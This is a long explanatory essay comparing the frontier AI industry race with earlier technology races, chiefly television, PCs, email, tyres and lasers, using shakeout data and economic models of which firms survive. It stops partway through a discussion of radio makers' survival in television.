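# What earlier technology races, such as television, the personal computer and email, can tell us about competition in AI

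## What counts as a technology race, and how can one race inform another?

In a technology race, several firms or governments develop the same new technology at the same time, each trying to get ahead of the others. Television, the personal computer (PC) and email are twentieth-century examples. Since November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, a race has developed in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the firms that build them. OpenAI's main rivals are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini. People often look to an earlier boom to predict how this race will end, but they reach opposite conclusions.

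Some expect the AI race to be won by a company that nobody has heard of yet. They usually cite the "browser wars" of the 1990s, when the start-up Netscape and Microsoft fought over the software that people used to reach the web. Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be born* (2025) points out that Google did not exist in 1996 or 1997, so the company that will make the winning chatbot may not exist today. The economist Joshua Gans uses another example from the 1990s, when he and many regulators expected the telephone companies to win the internet because they owned the lines into people's homes. Google won it instead, by solving information overload. Battelle, in *The Rhymes of Tech History*, draws on the PC software of the late 1980s and also expects the winning AI products to come from unknown companies.

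Others expect the winners to be incumbents, meaning firms already established in the market, or in a related one, when a new technology arrives. TechRadar's *Why OpenAI could become the next Netscape* uses the same browser wars to make this case, with Microsoft again standing between the start-up and its customers. Anthony (2025), in *I left consulting to begin teaching at Dartmouth*, draws on case studies from gunpowder to disposable diapers. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may not last as independent companies, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google could easily copy their business models. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, reach a similar conclusion through economic theory. They argue that AI firms need complementary assets, which are things other than the invention itself, such as data centres, and that incumbents can ration access to them. The likely result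 is an oligopoly, an industry with few sellers. Gans was replying to this paper.

The browser wars can support different predictions, depending on where the account stops. Microsoft beat Netscape, which suggests that incumbents win. But most of the money later turned out to be in search, which suggests that the two companies were fighting over the wrong product.

The standings in December 2026 don't settle whether a start-up or an incumbent will win the AI race. In an opinion piece, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) names a start-up, Anthropic, and an incumbent, Google, as the two remaining contenders. He also concedes that ChatGPT still leads among consumers.

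Writers have compared AI with many technologies besides browsers. Bochev (2025), in *AI isn't having a '90s internet moment*, likens AI to the computing of the 1960s, powerful but out of most people's reach, and calls for open standards and an open exchange for computing power. He runs such an exchange. The blogger Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, compares AI to email, whose technical rules anyone may use, although the businesses built on them are very large and concentrated. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and the series of computing booms from the PC to the smartphone.

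### Three meanings of "race"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "race", which covers at least three different contests.

In a contest for customers, firms sell rival products and try to take business from each other. The contest has no set end, so several firms can prosper for years, and one that falls behind can recover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion and OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to Pejic, and both were growing by roughly half every quarter. Firms also drop out. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, opens with the chatbot company Character.ai filing for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 and Anthropic raising $81.3 billion on the stock market in November.

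A contest to reach an invention first has a finish line, and the winner may take a prize that others cannot share, such as a patent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that any real race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why "there is no GDP race". They examine the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They think AGI counts as a finish line only if it gives its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Otherwise, the losers could eventually catch up, and the contest would look more like ordinary economic competition.

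In the remaining sense, a technology race is a contest between states for power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that scholars mostly avoid calling AI competition as a whole an "arms race", because AI has uses across the economy and is not a specific weapon. Many prefer "technology race", but accept that it could include an arms race in military AI. States can also compete for prestige, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in space.

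Researchers disagree about whether states are racing towards AGI at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says the belief that a race is under way has taken hold in the United States, and cites a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that there is no real race between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also thought in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun. They count a country as racing only if its main aim in AI policy is to get to AGI before others, so a government can spend heavily on AI without racing.

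Each of the older technologies fits some of these senses of "race" better than others. Television began as a contest to invent, with engineers in several countries working on rival systems in the 1920s and 1930s and fighting over patents. It had become a contest for customers by the time American households bought sets in large numbers, after the Second World War. The PC was a contest for customers almost from the start. Email developed on research networks without a race to invent it, and companies such as America Online (AOL) later competed to sell it to households. States did not compete over email, although the internet itself had its roots in Cold War government projects, as TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025) recounts.

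AI is a contest to win customers and to invent new technology, and many governments also treat it as a contest for power. We can therefore learn a good deal from the television, personal computer and email booms about who will sell AI, but much less about what happens if one laboratory or country reaches a milestone first.

### Terms and dates

Contests for customers often end in a shakeout, a sharp and lasting fall in the number of producers while the industry's output keeps growing. The term does not cover industries that lose producers because people have stopped buying the product.

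Network effects can leave an industry with few firms. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or make things for it. Evans gives the standard example in *How will OpenAI compete?* Developers wrote programs for Microsoft's Windows because almost all users had it, and users bought Windows PCs because almost all programs ran on them. Windows PCs also formed a platform, a set of technical standards on which many firms' products work together. Evans complains, fairly, that people in technology use "platform" for almost anything, from cloud computing to TikTok, but the narrower meaning is more useful for comparing industries.

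| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1941 | Commercial television broadcasting begins in the United States; sales of sets take off after the war |
| 1971 | The engineer Ray Tomlinson sends the first email between computers on a network |
| 1975 | The Altair 8800, a computer in kit form, starts the PC boom |
| 1981 | IBM, the largest computer maker, launches its PC |
| 1982 | Engineers publish SMTP, the open standard for sending email |
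| Mid-1990s | AOL and web browsers bring email and the web to home users (TIME) |
| 1997 | About 40% of American homes have a PC and 98% have a television (TIME) |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which passes 100 million users by 2023 (TIME) |
| January 2025 | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run (Nicolas) |
| July 2025 | The US government publishes an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) |
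| November 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange (Huxiu) |

Counting in years from the start of each race, AI in late 2026 is about where the PC was in 1979, two years before IBM entered the market. A forecast in 1979 that considered only the leading PC firms would have missed IBM, which later set the standard. Comparing the races by years may be misleading, though. Battelle notes that earlier shifts in computing took decades, while this one is happening over a few years.

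### When a lesson transfers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form of an argument from analogy. An old case resembles a new one in certain known respects and has some further feature, so we infer that the new case has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and nobody has found a general rule for telling good analogical arguments from bad ones.

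Counting similarities is not a sound way to judge an analogy. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. Gentner and Smith (2012) note that a dishwasher may look like a clothes dryer but works quite differently. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, accordingly defines analogy as a shared system of relations, whether or not the parts look alike.

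The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed conditions for judging arguments from analogy. The known similarities must be causally linked to the feature being inferred, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that link. Applying an earlier technology race to AI therefore requires finding what caused its outcome and checking whether the same cause is present in AI.

*Is OpenAI Today's Netscape?* (Battelle, 2025) attributes Netscape's loss of its lead to Microsoft's control of Windows, which gave Microsoft advantages in distribution and price. For the comparison to hold in AI, a rival would have to control the route to the customer. Such rivals exist in the consumer market. Google has its search engine and smartphones, and Evans wrote in early 2026 that Google and Meta were quickly gaining users with chatbots that most people could hardly tell from ChatGPT. Control of distribution seems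 to matter less in the business market. Anthropic has no comparable channel of its own, yet Pejic credits it with 55% of what companies spend on direct access to language models. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The Netscape analogy therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to the consumer market but a poor guide to the business market.

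The comparison with Windows is weaker. Evans finds no network effect in AI models so far, because users of an AI-based product don't know or care which model it runs on. But he suggests a different cause could produce a similar result, since the cost of staying at the frontier may rise until only a handful of firms can pay it, as happened with airliners and advanced chips.

Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity of the laboratory. He guessed correctly that pointed metal rods would also attract lightning, though he knew of no mechanism. A strong enough pattern can justify an expectation by itself, so failures across many industries are worth counting even where the causes are unclear. Unlike a forecaster of the AI industry, however, Franklin could also propose an experiment to test his guess.

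Some analogies show only that an idea deserves investigation, while others make it probable. Google's late entry into search shows that an unknown firm could win in AI. Gans goes further and says that history makes today's leaders unlikely to win, but one episode isn't enough evidence for that claim.

### How historical comparisons go wrong

The most common mistake is to choose only famous cases. Netscape comes up often because people remember it, which doesn't show that it was typical. Anthony's book has the same problem, since it studies eleven innovations that changed the world and none that didn't. A better method is to define a class of cases first and then collect as many as possible. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports on a search through nearly 800 technologies that found about 200 booms requiring heavy physical construction. Three in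 four of those booms ended in a bust, a base rate that individual stories like Netscape's could not provide.

Within a case, a related error is to count only the firms that survived. According to *Blind to Disruption* (Blank, 2025), only one carriage maker, Studebaker, survived by becoming a car company. Someone who studied Studebaker alone might conclude that its early decisions saved it, but that holds only if the carriage makers that failed decided differently. Huxiu's study guards against this error by drawing on archives of dead companies as well as industry rankings and stock-market lists. It found that other firms absorbed between 60% and 80% of the AI companies that failed, so "failure" needs a careful definition. The study looked for companies of some significance in each wave, so small firms that vanished quietly are probably still missing.

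A comparison can also fail because the new case contains a cause that the old ones lacked, which studying the old cases will not reveal. AI, for example, helps with the research that produces better AI. Television sets did not help anyone design better television sets, and although engineers used PCs to design later PCs, people still did the thinking. Governments also treat AI as a strategic and military technology, which they never did with email. For cases like this, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May taught officials to write down what they knew, what was unclear and what they were presuming, and then to list likenesses and differences before relying on any precedent. War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes the method.

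Such a list can weaken the argument of the person who makes it. Battelle uses the history of PC software to predict that unknown companies will win, then adds that today's incumbents are the most powerful organisations in human history. The incumbents of the 1980s were less powerful, and if that allowed newcomers to win, the precedent supports his prediction much less.

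## How many firms failed in earlier races, and why did so few survive?

Most firms that entered the American car and PC industries lasted no more than five years, according to Open University's *Live fast, die young*. In *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, Buenstorf and Steven Klepper traced tyre makers through old trade directories and found that over 56% of those that entered between 1917 and 1922 survived less than five years. Klepper and Kenneth Simons counted television manufacturers in a study of radio firms that moved into television. The car, PC, tyre and television industries all had a shakeout.

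| US industry | Peak number of producers | Number later | Entrants still producing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television sets | 92 in 1951 (31 in 1947) | 38 in 1958, 15 in 1974, 3 in 1989 | 3 of 177 in 1989 | Klepper and Simons, study of radio firms |
| PCs | 286 in 1987 | – | 20% in 1999 | Open University |
| Cars | 271 in 1909 | 3 domestic firms in the end | 33% in 1926 | Open University |
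| Tyres | 278 in 1922 (157 in 1917) | 122 in 1929, 49 in 1950 | about 9% in 1950 | Buenstorf and Klepper |

The survival rates cover different lengths of time, so PCs were not necessarily a riskier business than cars. The car figure covers up to 22 years, the PC figure about 25 and the television figure more than 40. The tyre figure is a rough calculation from the 530 firms that had entered by 1930 and the few that came later.

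The number of television makers fell fastest early on, from 92 in 1951 to 38 in 1958, a net decline of about 12% a year. The decline slowed to under 6% a year from 1958 to 1974. It then sped up to about 10% a year until 1989, but this was a loss of only 12 firms because few were left.

Net declines understate the risk to each firm, because newcomers partly replace the firms that leave. The exit hazard, the probability that a firm still in an industry leaves within the next year, measures that risk directly. In tyres it averaged 7.6% from 1905 to 1922 and 19.7% from 1922 to 1930. The number of tyre makers fell by 156 between 1922 and 1929, but roughly 220 firms left in those years, and about 65 others entered during the shakeout. Tyre output grew strongly until 1929, so falling demand can't explain these exits. The later drop to 49 firms is harder to interpret because that period includes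 the Great Depression.

Counts also vary with the source. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2025) uses a sales almanac that leaves out many small firms, and finds a peak of about 55 car makers. The trade registers that Klepper and Simons used give a peak of about 275. Klepper's lecture slides, *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, show television makers falling from 105 to 21, a less severe shakeout than the fall from 92 to three. All of these sources show a large decline, but their counts differ too much to support a survival rate accurate to the nearest percentage point.

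A larger problem for forecasting is that these industries aren't typical. Klepper's slides describe cars, tyres and television as extreme cases. *Explaining the Shakeout Process* (Tong, 2007) cites an earlier study of 16 new products, nine of which had shakeouts. Jovanovic (2006) says that most industries go through one. It is therefore reasonable to expect a shakeout in a new industry, but a forecaster who starts from television will probably overestimate how severe it will be.

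Many firms can also enter and leave an industry without taking much market share from the leaders. Mazzucato (2002), in *The PC Industry*, compared the first three decades of the car and PC industries and found that firms entered and left both at high rates. In PCs, however, market shares stayed fairly stable until the 1990s.

### What counts as failure

A firm drops out of these counts when it stops making the product, whether it closed, sold itself to another company, merged with a rival, or gave up that product line and kept the others. General Electric, one of the American television makers of 1966 listed by the market analyst Allen Nogee, no longer makes televisions but never went out of business. In 1986 it bought RCA, another firm on the list, and broke it up. The names RCA, Emerson and Westinghouse still appear on television sets, but other companies make them.

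Market exit is the right measure of failure for someone who wants to know who will be selling a technology in ten years. An investor or an employee would want to know whether the firm closed or found a buyer, and at what price. Counting only closures would give considerably fewer failures. If other firms had absorbed 60% to 80% of the 174 television makers that left, as in Huxiu's study of AI companies, only 35 to 70 would have closed outright, though the real proportion may have been quite different.

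The count also depends on the starting point. A trade directory lists a firm once it has something to sell, so it misses people who tried to start a car company and never got that far. Open University cites research that found 3,845 attempts to start making cars in the United States, of which 11% reached the market. The 33% survival rate applies only to firms that had already reached the market.

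### Why research favours large firms

Klepper's explanation for shakeouts begins with the fact that a cost-saving idea costs the same to develop whether a firm uses it on a thousand products or a million. In his model, the cost to firm *i* of making one unit in year *t* is

c_it = c_t − a_i·g(r_it) + ε_it

Here c_t is the cost that every firm can reach using last year's knowledge. The firm spends r_it on research, which saves it g(r_it) per unit. Each extra dollar of research saves less than the one before. a_i measures how good the firm is at research, which depends on its experience before it entered and never changes. ε_it is a random shock, such as an unlucky year in the factory. Buenstorf and Klepper use a simpler version without the shock.

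The firm's profit is its margin on each unit multiplied by its output, minus what it spends on research and on growing. Growing costs money because the firm has to find customers and take on workers and machines. Each increase in the speed of growth costs more than the last, which prevents the best firm from taking the whole market in its first year. In the model, doubling output doubles production costs, so any advantage of size has to come from research.

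Suppose one television maker sells a million sets a year and another sells 50,000. Each could spend $500,000 on a project that takes $2 off the cost of a set. The large firm would save $2 million and come out $1.5 million ahead. The small firm would save $100,000 and lose $400,000, so it turns the project down, even though its engineers are just as good. It would need to sell 250,000 sets to break even. It could choose a cheaper project, but that project would save its rival 20 times as much. In the model, a firm keeps spending on research until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar across all its output, so a firm with more output spends more.

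The small firm can survive without doing research while prices are high. If a set sells for $1 more than the common cost c_t, the small firm earns $50,000 a year. The large firm earns $3 a set, or $2.5 million a year after paying for its project. This profit encourages the large firm and others like it to expand, and as they sell more sets, the price drops. The common cost also drops, because the model assumes that everyone can copy last year's improvements for free, but the price drops faster. Once the price is 50 cents below the common cost, the small firm loses $25,000 a year and leaves. The large firm still makes $1 million a year on a million sets, provided it finds another $2 saving each year.

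Copying keeps the small firm only a year behind, so it never loses access to the technology. But it has too few sales to pay for getting ahead, and the price already reflects what the larger firms can do.

The same squeeze stops new firms from entering. An entrant has to start small, because growing fast is expensive, so it needs a high price to cover its costs. Eventually the price is too low for any new firm to enter, however good it is at research. After that, firms leave and none replace them. The firms that entered last and are worst at research leave first, because they are the smallest. Early entrants should last longer on average, though a later entrant that is better at research can outlast them, and a bad enough shock can force out a firm that would otherwise have survived.

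In the tyre industry, firms that entered before 1917 survived for 13 years on average, compared with seven for those that entered between 1917 and 1922 and six for later entrants. Klepper counts 11 future industry leaders among the 105 firms that entered by 1911, but only five among the 406 that entered from 1912 to 1925. Research was also concentrated, as the model implies. Buenstorf and Klepper found that the five largest tyre makers received 78% of the patents assigned to tyre firms between 1901 and 1930, more than their share of the market, while 455 of the 530 entrants never received one.

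These figures don't prove that size caused the research. A well-run firm might both grow quickly and invent a lot, and the two economists admit that cause and effect are hard to separate here. The original model also doesn't predict the rush of new firms that commonly comes just before a shakeout. In tyres, 249 firms entered in the five years before the peak.

To fill the gap, they point to the cord tyre. Older tyres were made from woven cotton, whose crossed threads rubbed together and overheated. The cord tyre used parallel threads, ran cooler and lasted longer, but cost more. In 1917 it accounted for 10% of sales and only ten firms made it. Some established firms doubted that it would catch on, which left room for newcomers who thought it would. By 1922 it had almost half the market. Then an improvement by the tyre maker Firestone led to the wide, comfortable "balloon" tyre, and by 1925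 nearly every tyre sold was a cord tyre. Firms that were making cord tyres in 1920 were about half as likely to leave the industry in any later year as firms that were not. The cord tyre thus attracted many entrants and then helped to drive most of them out, while the leaders stayed ahead.

### Standard designs and outside inventions

In 1993 James Utterback and Fernando Suárez proposed a different explanation. In a young industry nobody knows which version of the product buyers will want. Firms hesitate to buy specialised machinery that a change of design could make useless, and newcomers can get in by offering something original. Eventually a dominant design emerges, meaning a version that most producers and buyers accept as standard. Firms can then safely invest in making that version cheaply, and skill in production becomes more valuable than new ideas. If this is right, firms should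 start leaving in large numbers soon after the standard appears, and they should be the ones that are poor at manufacturing.

The Open University accepts this account for both cars and PCs. It dates the standard car to around 1910, soon after Ford introduced the Model T, and the standard PC to around 1990, when Microsoft's Windows and Intel's processors became the usual combination. These dates fit only loosely, because the number of PC makers had already peaked in 1987, and *Science and industry evolution* (Buenstorf and Heinisch, 2018) dates the start of the car shakeout to 1907, the year before the Model T. The IBM PC of 1981 could be treated as the dominant design instead, but the number of PC makers kept rising for six years after it appeared. The theory is difficult to prove wrong if historians can pick the dominant design after they know when the firms left.

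Patents allow a stricter test of the dominant-design explanation. Buenstorf and Klepper found that tyre firms' patents on processes and machinery rose steadily from 1910 and had overtaken their patents on products by 1915, seven years before the number of firms peaked. If the explanation were right, this shift from improving the product to improving production should have come at about the time of the dominant design, but the obvious candidate, the balloon tyre, dates from 1923.

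Boyan Jovanovic and Glenn MacDonald proposed that the cause was a single invention from outside the industry. In their model, which *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) applies to tyres, one invention creates the industry and a later one raises the most efficient size for a firm. The second invention draws in a new wave of firms hoping to master it. Those that succeed expand and push the price down until the firms that failed gain nothing by staying. The model therefore predicts a surge of entry when the second invention arrives, followed by the exit of firms that couldn't put it to use, whatever their age or previous size.

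For tyres, they identified the invention as the Banbury mixer of 1916, a machine that blended rubber with chemicals. They ruled out car sales as the cause of the shakeout, and found no other invention that seemed to have raised the efficient size of a tyre maker enough to cause it. The date fits well, since the rush of new firms began in 1917.

There is less evidence that tyre firms struggled to master the Banbury mixer. Buenstorf and Klepper found 17 tyre patents that mentioned Banbury, 15 of which listed him as the inventor, compared with 152 that mentioned the cord tyre. Patents are an imperfect guide, because a tyre maker could buy a mixer and learn to run it without inventing anything. But the supplier also helped customers adapt the mixer to their factories, so it would be surprising if hundreds of firms had failed to master it. The leading tyre makers were also far larger than efficient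 production required, so efficient factory size cannot explain why so few firms were left.

Beraja and Buera have since revised this model, and their version fits the record better. Jovanovic and MacDonald assumed that there are many firms, each too small to affect the others, and in their model firms leave all at once when the price drops far enough. If there are only a few firms instead, each has a reason to stay in the hope that a rival leaves first. Firms then leave gradually, and their number can rise again for a while before it falls. The shakeout is sharpest where a successful firm's costs drop furthest below everyone else's.

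Some economists explain the failures without reference to technology. Horvath, Schivardi and Woywode suggested in 2001 that early firms' good results attract many imitators who don't know how able they are. They find out by entering the market, and the less able ones leave. This probably describes part of what happened in tyres, where the latest entrants did worst. But it implies that a firm's technology shouldn't affect its survival, yet among the firms that entered after 1917, those making cord tyres were 40% less likely to leave in a given year.

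*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) compared Klepper's theory with the dominant-design and outside-invention theories, using cars, tyres, television and penicillin. According to the research wiki AcaWiki, no theory fitted every case. In all four industries early entrants came to dominate, the leading firms produced most of the innovation, and single inventions rarely stood out from the steady improvements. This favours Klepper's model over the outside-invention theory. The dominant-design theory fitted television and penicillin poorly, because product innovation increased after the shakeout began. Klepper's model didn't fully fit those two industries either. It assumes that size helps firms mainly by lowering production costs, but work on production methods was strongest at the start and then declined. Klepper and Simons concluded that size must also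 help firms improve the product.

Klepper had a stake in the result and co-wrote the tyre study that contradicted his rivals' explanations. Even so, the evidence on which firms survived is hard to reconcile with those explanations. If he is right, sales and research budgets are better predictors of which firms will last than the arrival of an agreed standard.

None of this determines how soon a shakeout comes. Jovanovic finds that shakeouts tend to come sooner where technology improves faster, and suggests that this is because firms have to replace their equipment earlier. A natural time for a firm to leave the industry is when its machines are out of date and it can't justify buying new ones.

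### Why a bigger market may not hold more firms

The economist John Sutton explained why growth in a market often doesn't help small firms that fail because they sell too little, even though there is more business to share.

A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves the industry, such as spending on failed research. Some sunk costs are required to enter the industry and stay the same however large the market becomes. Others, called endogenous sunk costs, are those a firm chooses to take on to improve its product, and they rise as the market grows. Research and advertising are the usual examples.

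The difference has a large effect on how many firms can survive. In a standard textbook model, in which buyers spend a total of S and N identical firms compete for the money, each firm earns S/N² before paying its sunk costs. If S is $900 million a year and each firm has to spend $100 million a year on research to keep up, three firms can survive, because $900 million divided by nine is $100 million. If the market then grows fourfold, to $3.6 billion a year, and research still costs each firm $100 million, six firms can survive. But if competition drives research spending up to $400 million per firm, there is still room for only three.

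Research spending can rise like this because a better product is worth more in a bigger market. If six firms divided the larger market and kept spending the same amount, any one of them could gain by spending more to improve its product and take customers from the other five. Its rivals would have to spend more too or lose customers, and some couldn't afford to.

This outcome depends on four conditions.

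1. Spending on research or advertising can go on improving the product, or its reputation, without soon reaching a limit.
2. Enough buyers will choose a better product over a cheaper one.
3. Most of the cost of a better product lies in developing it. If each unit also costs much more to make, firms with plainer products can survive by charging less.
4. The products are close substitutes, so an improvement to one of them wins customers from across the whole market.

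If one of these conditions doesn't hold, a market can support more firms as it grows. Restaurants are an example, because research by one restaurant won't win over diners in another city, and better meals usually cost more to produce.

Sutton's theory limits how many firms can last, while Klepper's is better at predicting which ones will. Tong uses Sutton's theory to explain why many firms entered and left the tyre industry at the same time. This had puzzled economists, who expected firms to enter if the business was profitable and leave if it wasn't. Tong treats the industry as a set of separate markets that opened one after another. Firms rush into each market when it opens. Later, an innovation arrives and every firm in that market has to decide whether to pay for a better product. The market can't support that spending by all of them, so some leave, while other firms are still entering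 a newer market. Added together, the markets show heavy entry and exit in the same years.

Firms can therefore enter such an industry easily but struggle to stay in it. Tong reports that, in industries that go through a shakeout, more than half of new entrants generally drop out within five to ten years. A large number of start-ups is therefore weak evidence that an industry will stay competitive. In the tyre industry, the number of new firms was highest in the years just before the collapse.

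### Why lasers went decades without a shakeout

The laser industry is the best-documented exception. Firms began selling lasers in the United States in the early 1960s, and the number of producers rose for about 35 years. Klepper and Thompson (2003), in *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure*, attribute this to the variety of lasers and their uses, which divided the industry into small markets they call submarkets. A laser for eye surgery differs in power and wavelength from one for cutting metal or scanning barcodes, and a customer who needs one can't use another.

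The laser industry did not meet the fourth of Sutton's conditions because, as Buenstorf and Heinisch explain, each submarket was too small to set off a contest in research spending. A firm that made a better surgical laser gained customers only among surgeons, so it never sold enough to fund research that would push out the makers of other lasers. Inventors also kept finding new uses for lasers, and each use opened a submarket in which a newcomer faced few established rivals.

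However, 328 of the 464 laser firms that entered between 1961 and 1994, or 71%, had left by the end of that period. More than half of the entrants only ever made one type of laser, and about 15% of the firms making a single type left each year. That is twice the rate at which tyre makers left before their shakeout. Among firms making three types, 8% left each year, and no firm making six or more types left. When a better technology replaced one type of laser, firms that also made other types could carry on, but firms that made only that type could not.

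The laser industry therefore had the high failure rate that people associate with a shakeout, but it had no shakeout because new firms arrived faster than old ones left. The failure rate matters more to someone deciding whether to join a start-up, while someone worried about monopoly has more reason to care whether other firms replace those that fail.

The US laser industry stopped being an exception in the late 1990s. From 1996 to 2007 the number of producers fell from 172 to 87, about 6% a year, although sales kept growing. In *Latent Submarket Dynamics and Industry Evolution* (2014), Ajay Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper link the change to the merging of submarkets. A newer kind of laser, the diode-pumped solid-state laser, could do many jobs that had each needed a different laser. Its market was big enough to justify research on cutting costs, and as it became cheaper it displaced more of the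 specialised types, so firms that had never competed with each other began to do so. This strongly supports the submarket explanation, because the shakeout came once the barriers between submarkets fell.

German firms faced much the same technology, but Buenstorf and Heinisch found no shakeout in Germany after 50 years. The number of producers levelled off in the late 1990s, as new firms replaced those that failed, sold up or moved to other markets. They attribute this partly to reforms that made it easier for university researchers to start companies, after which academic start-ups became more competitive. If so, a supply of capable new firms can delay a shakeout, or perhaps prevent one, even when the technology gives large producers an advantage.

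Submarkets may also help explain the timing of the other shakeouts. Klepper and Thompson suggest that early car and tyre makers specialised in particular models and perhaps regions, which protected them until the leading firms expanded across the country and offered a full range. Television had few submarkets from the beginning. The same set suited most households, and the only major innovation, colour, succeeded more than 15 years after the industry began. This could be why most television makers entered within five years and the number fell so soon afterwards. This explanation is tentative because Klepper and Thompson's model was built for industries like lasers and does not itself produce a shakeout.

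A new submarket can also bring down firms that have already survived a shakeout. Four companies led the American tyre industry for over 60 years, until the radial tyre, which began as a product for small European cars, took over much of the market. All four lost a lot of business, and three sold out to foreign producers. The leaders in computer disk drives changed three times, as smaller drives designed for minicomputers, PCs and laptops improved enough to replace the larger ones. Ernst (1997), in *High-Tech Competition Puzzles*, found that four firms took almost 85% of the world's disk-drive revenue in 1995. They were still fighting constant price wars, and the lead could change very quickly.

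## Who won television, and did being early decide it?

Most of the companies that survived the television shakeout had already made radios before they made televisions. The inventors of television and the first companies to sell sets did much worse.

The leading radio company was the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). General Electric formed it in 1919 at the urging of the US Navy, which did not want the British company Marconi to dominate a military technology. *Organizing the Electronic Century* (Langlois, 2007) describes how RCA collected the rights to more than 2,000 patents, including nearly every important one in radio. An average of 187 firms a year entered the radio business between 1923 and 1926, and most soon failed. After the courts upheld RCA's patents in 1927, RCA at first licensed them to only 25 large manufacturers, for a 7.5% royalty plus damages for past infringement. Licensees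 had to pay for the whole package of patents even if they used only some of them, so most had little reason to do their own research.

RCA hoped to control television in the same way. Its executive David Sarnoff funded Vladimir Zworykin, an engineer developing a fully electronic system. But Philo Farnsworth, an independent inventor, had built a rival system and held patents that RCA needed. In 1939 RCA agreed to pay him royalties, although its usual policy was to collect them from others. Farnsworth also went into manufacturing, but his company was in trouble by 1949, when the conglomerate ITT bought it. Another inventor, Allen Du Mont, was selling electronic sets in 1938, a year before RCA, but his company stopped making them in 1958.

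Few people bought a television set before the war, because there was little to watch and manufacturers disagreed about the signal that sets should receive. In 1941 an industry committee settled on a standard close to the one RCA wanted, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, adopted it. Commercial broadcasting began that summer. Then the United States entered the war and the government stopped set production, so manufacturers did not really start competing for customers until 1946.

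The delay helped the industry. Radar screens used the same kind of picture tube as televisions, and wartime advances in mass-producing the tubes halved the price of a set after the war. About 9% of American homes had a television in 1950, 65% in 1955 and 87% in 1960.

### Why RCA helped its rivals

In 1947 RCA invited the other television makers to its factory in New Jersey, showed them how it made its sets and gave each of them the blueprints of its most popular model. RCA benefited when its competitors sold more televisions. It collected royalties from them, sold them picture tubes and owned the broadcaster NBC, whose audience grew with every set sold. From 1952 to 1956 RCA took in $96 million from television patents, about 77% of the industry's patent income. According to an estimate that Langlois cites, these fees raised the price of a television by only about 2%, too little to keep competitors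 out.

The policy made it easier for another firm to outsell RCA in sets. Zenith, a Chicago radio maker, and RCA together held about a third of the market in the 1950s, and Zenith had overtaken RCA in black-and-white sets by the end of the decade. RCA had not been a low-cost producer even in radio, and its research now benefited every firm with a licence. RCA could accept second place in sets as long as its patents, tubes and broadcasting paid well.

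RCA also bore most of the cost of developing colour television. The rival broadcaster CBS moved first, asking the FCC in 1947 to approve a partly mechanical colour system. RCA was working on an electronic system whose broadcasts existing sets could show in black and white, but it wasn't ready in time, and the FCC approved the CBS system. Existing sets couldn't receive CBS's colour broadcasts, and CBS's colour sets couldn't receive existing programmes (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*).

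CBS therefore had to sell colour sets quickly, before most homes bought a black-and-white one. But the Korean War halted production of colour equipment, while black-and-white sets kept selling. In 1953 the FCC reversed its decision and adopted a compatible standard based largely on RCA's work. CBS had won approval first, but that approval became less valuable as more black-and-white sets were sold.

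RCA then had to wait for customers. Only 0.5% of American homes had a colour set five years after the launch, and 2.9% after ten. RCA paid for the research, the factories and the colour programmes on NBC, while most of its competitors held back until demand grew. RCA eventually made money from colour, partly because it was at first the only maker of the picture tubes.

### What radio experience was worth

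Klepper and Simons wanted to measure how much a background in radio helped television manufacturers, so they compiled a list of 265 radio producers and another of every firm that entered television manufacturing. The radio list included companies that never made a television, so they could also examine which radio firms chose to enter. Larger and more experienced firms were more likely to do so.

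They then compared the firms that left in a given year with those still producing, to estimate how much a characteristic such as radio experience multiplies a firm's chance of leaving that year (its exit hazard). Among the 134 firms that had entered television by 1951, radio experience cut the exit hazard by about 60%. Having been a large radio producer cut it by about a further 60%.

These effects compound over time. Suppose a firm with no background in radio had a 20% chance of leaving the industry each year. A small radio firm's chance would be 8%, and a large one's about 3%. After ten years, roughly 11% of the firms from outside radio would still be making televisions, compared with 43% of the small radio firms and 72% of the large ones. The real chances of leaving changed from year to year, but no firm from outside radio ever won a significant share of the market.

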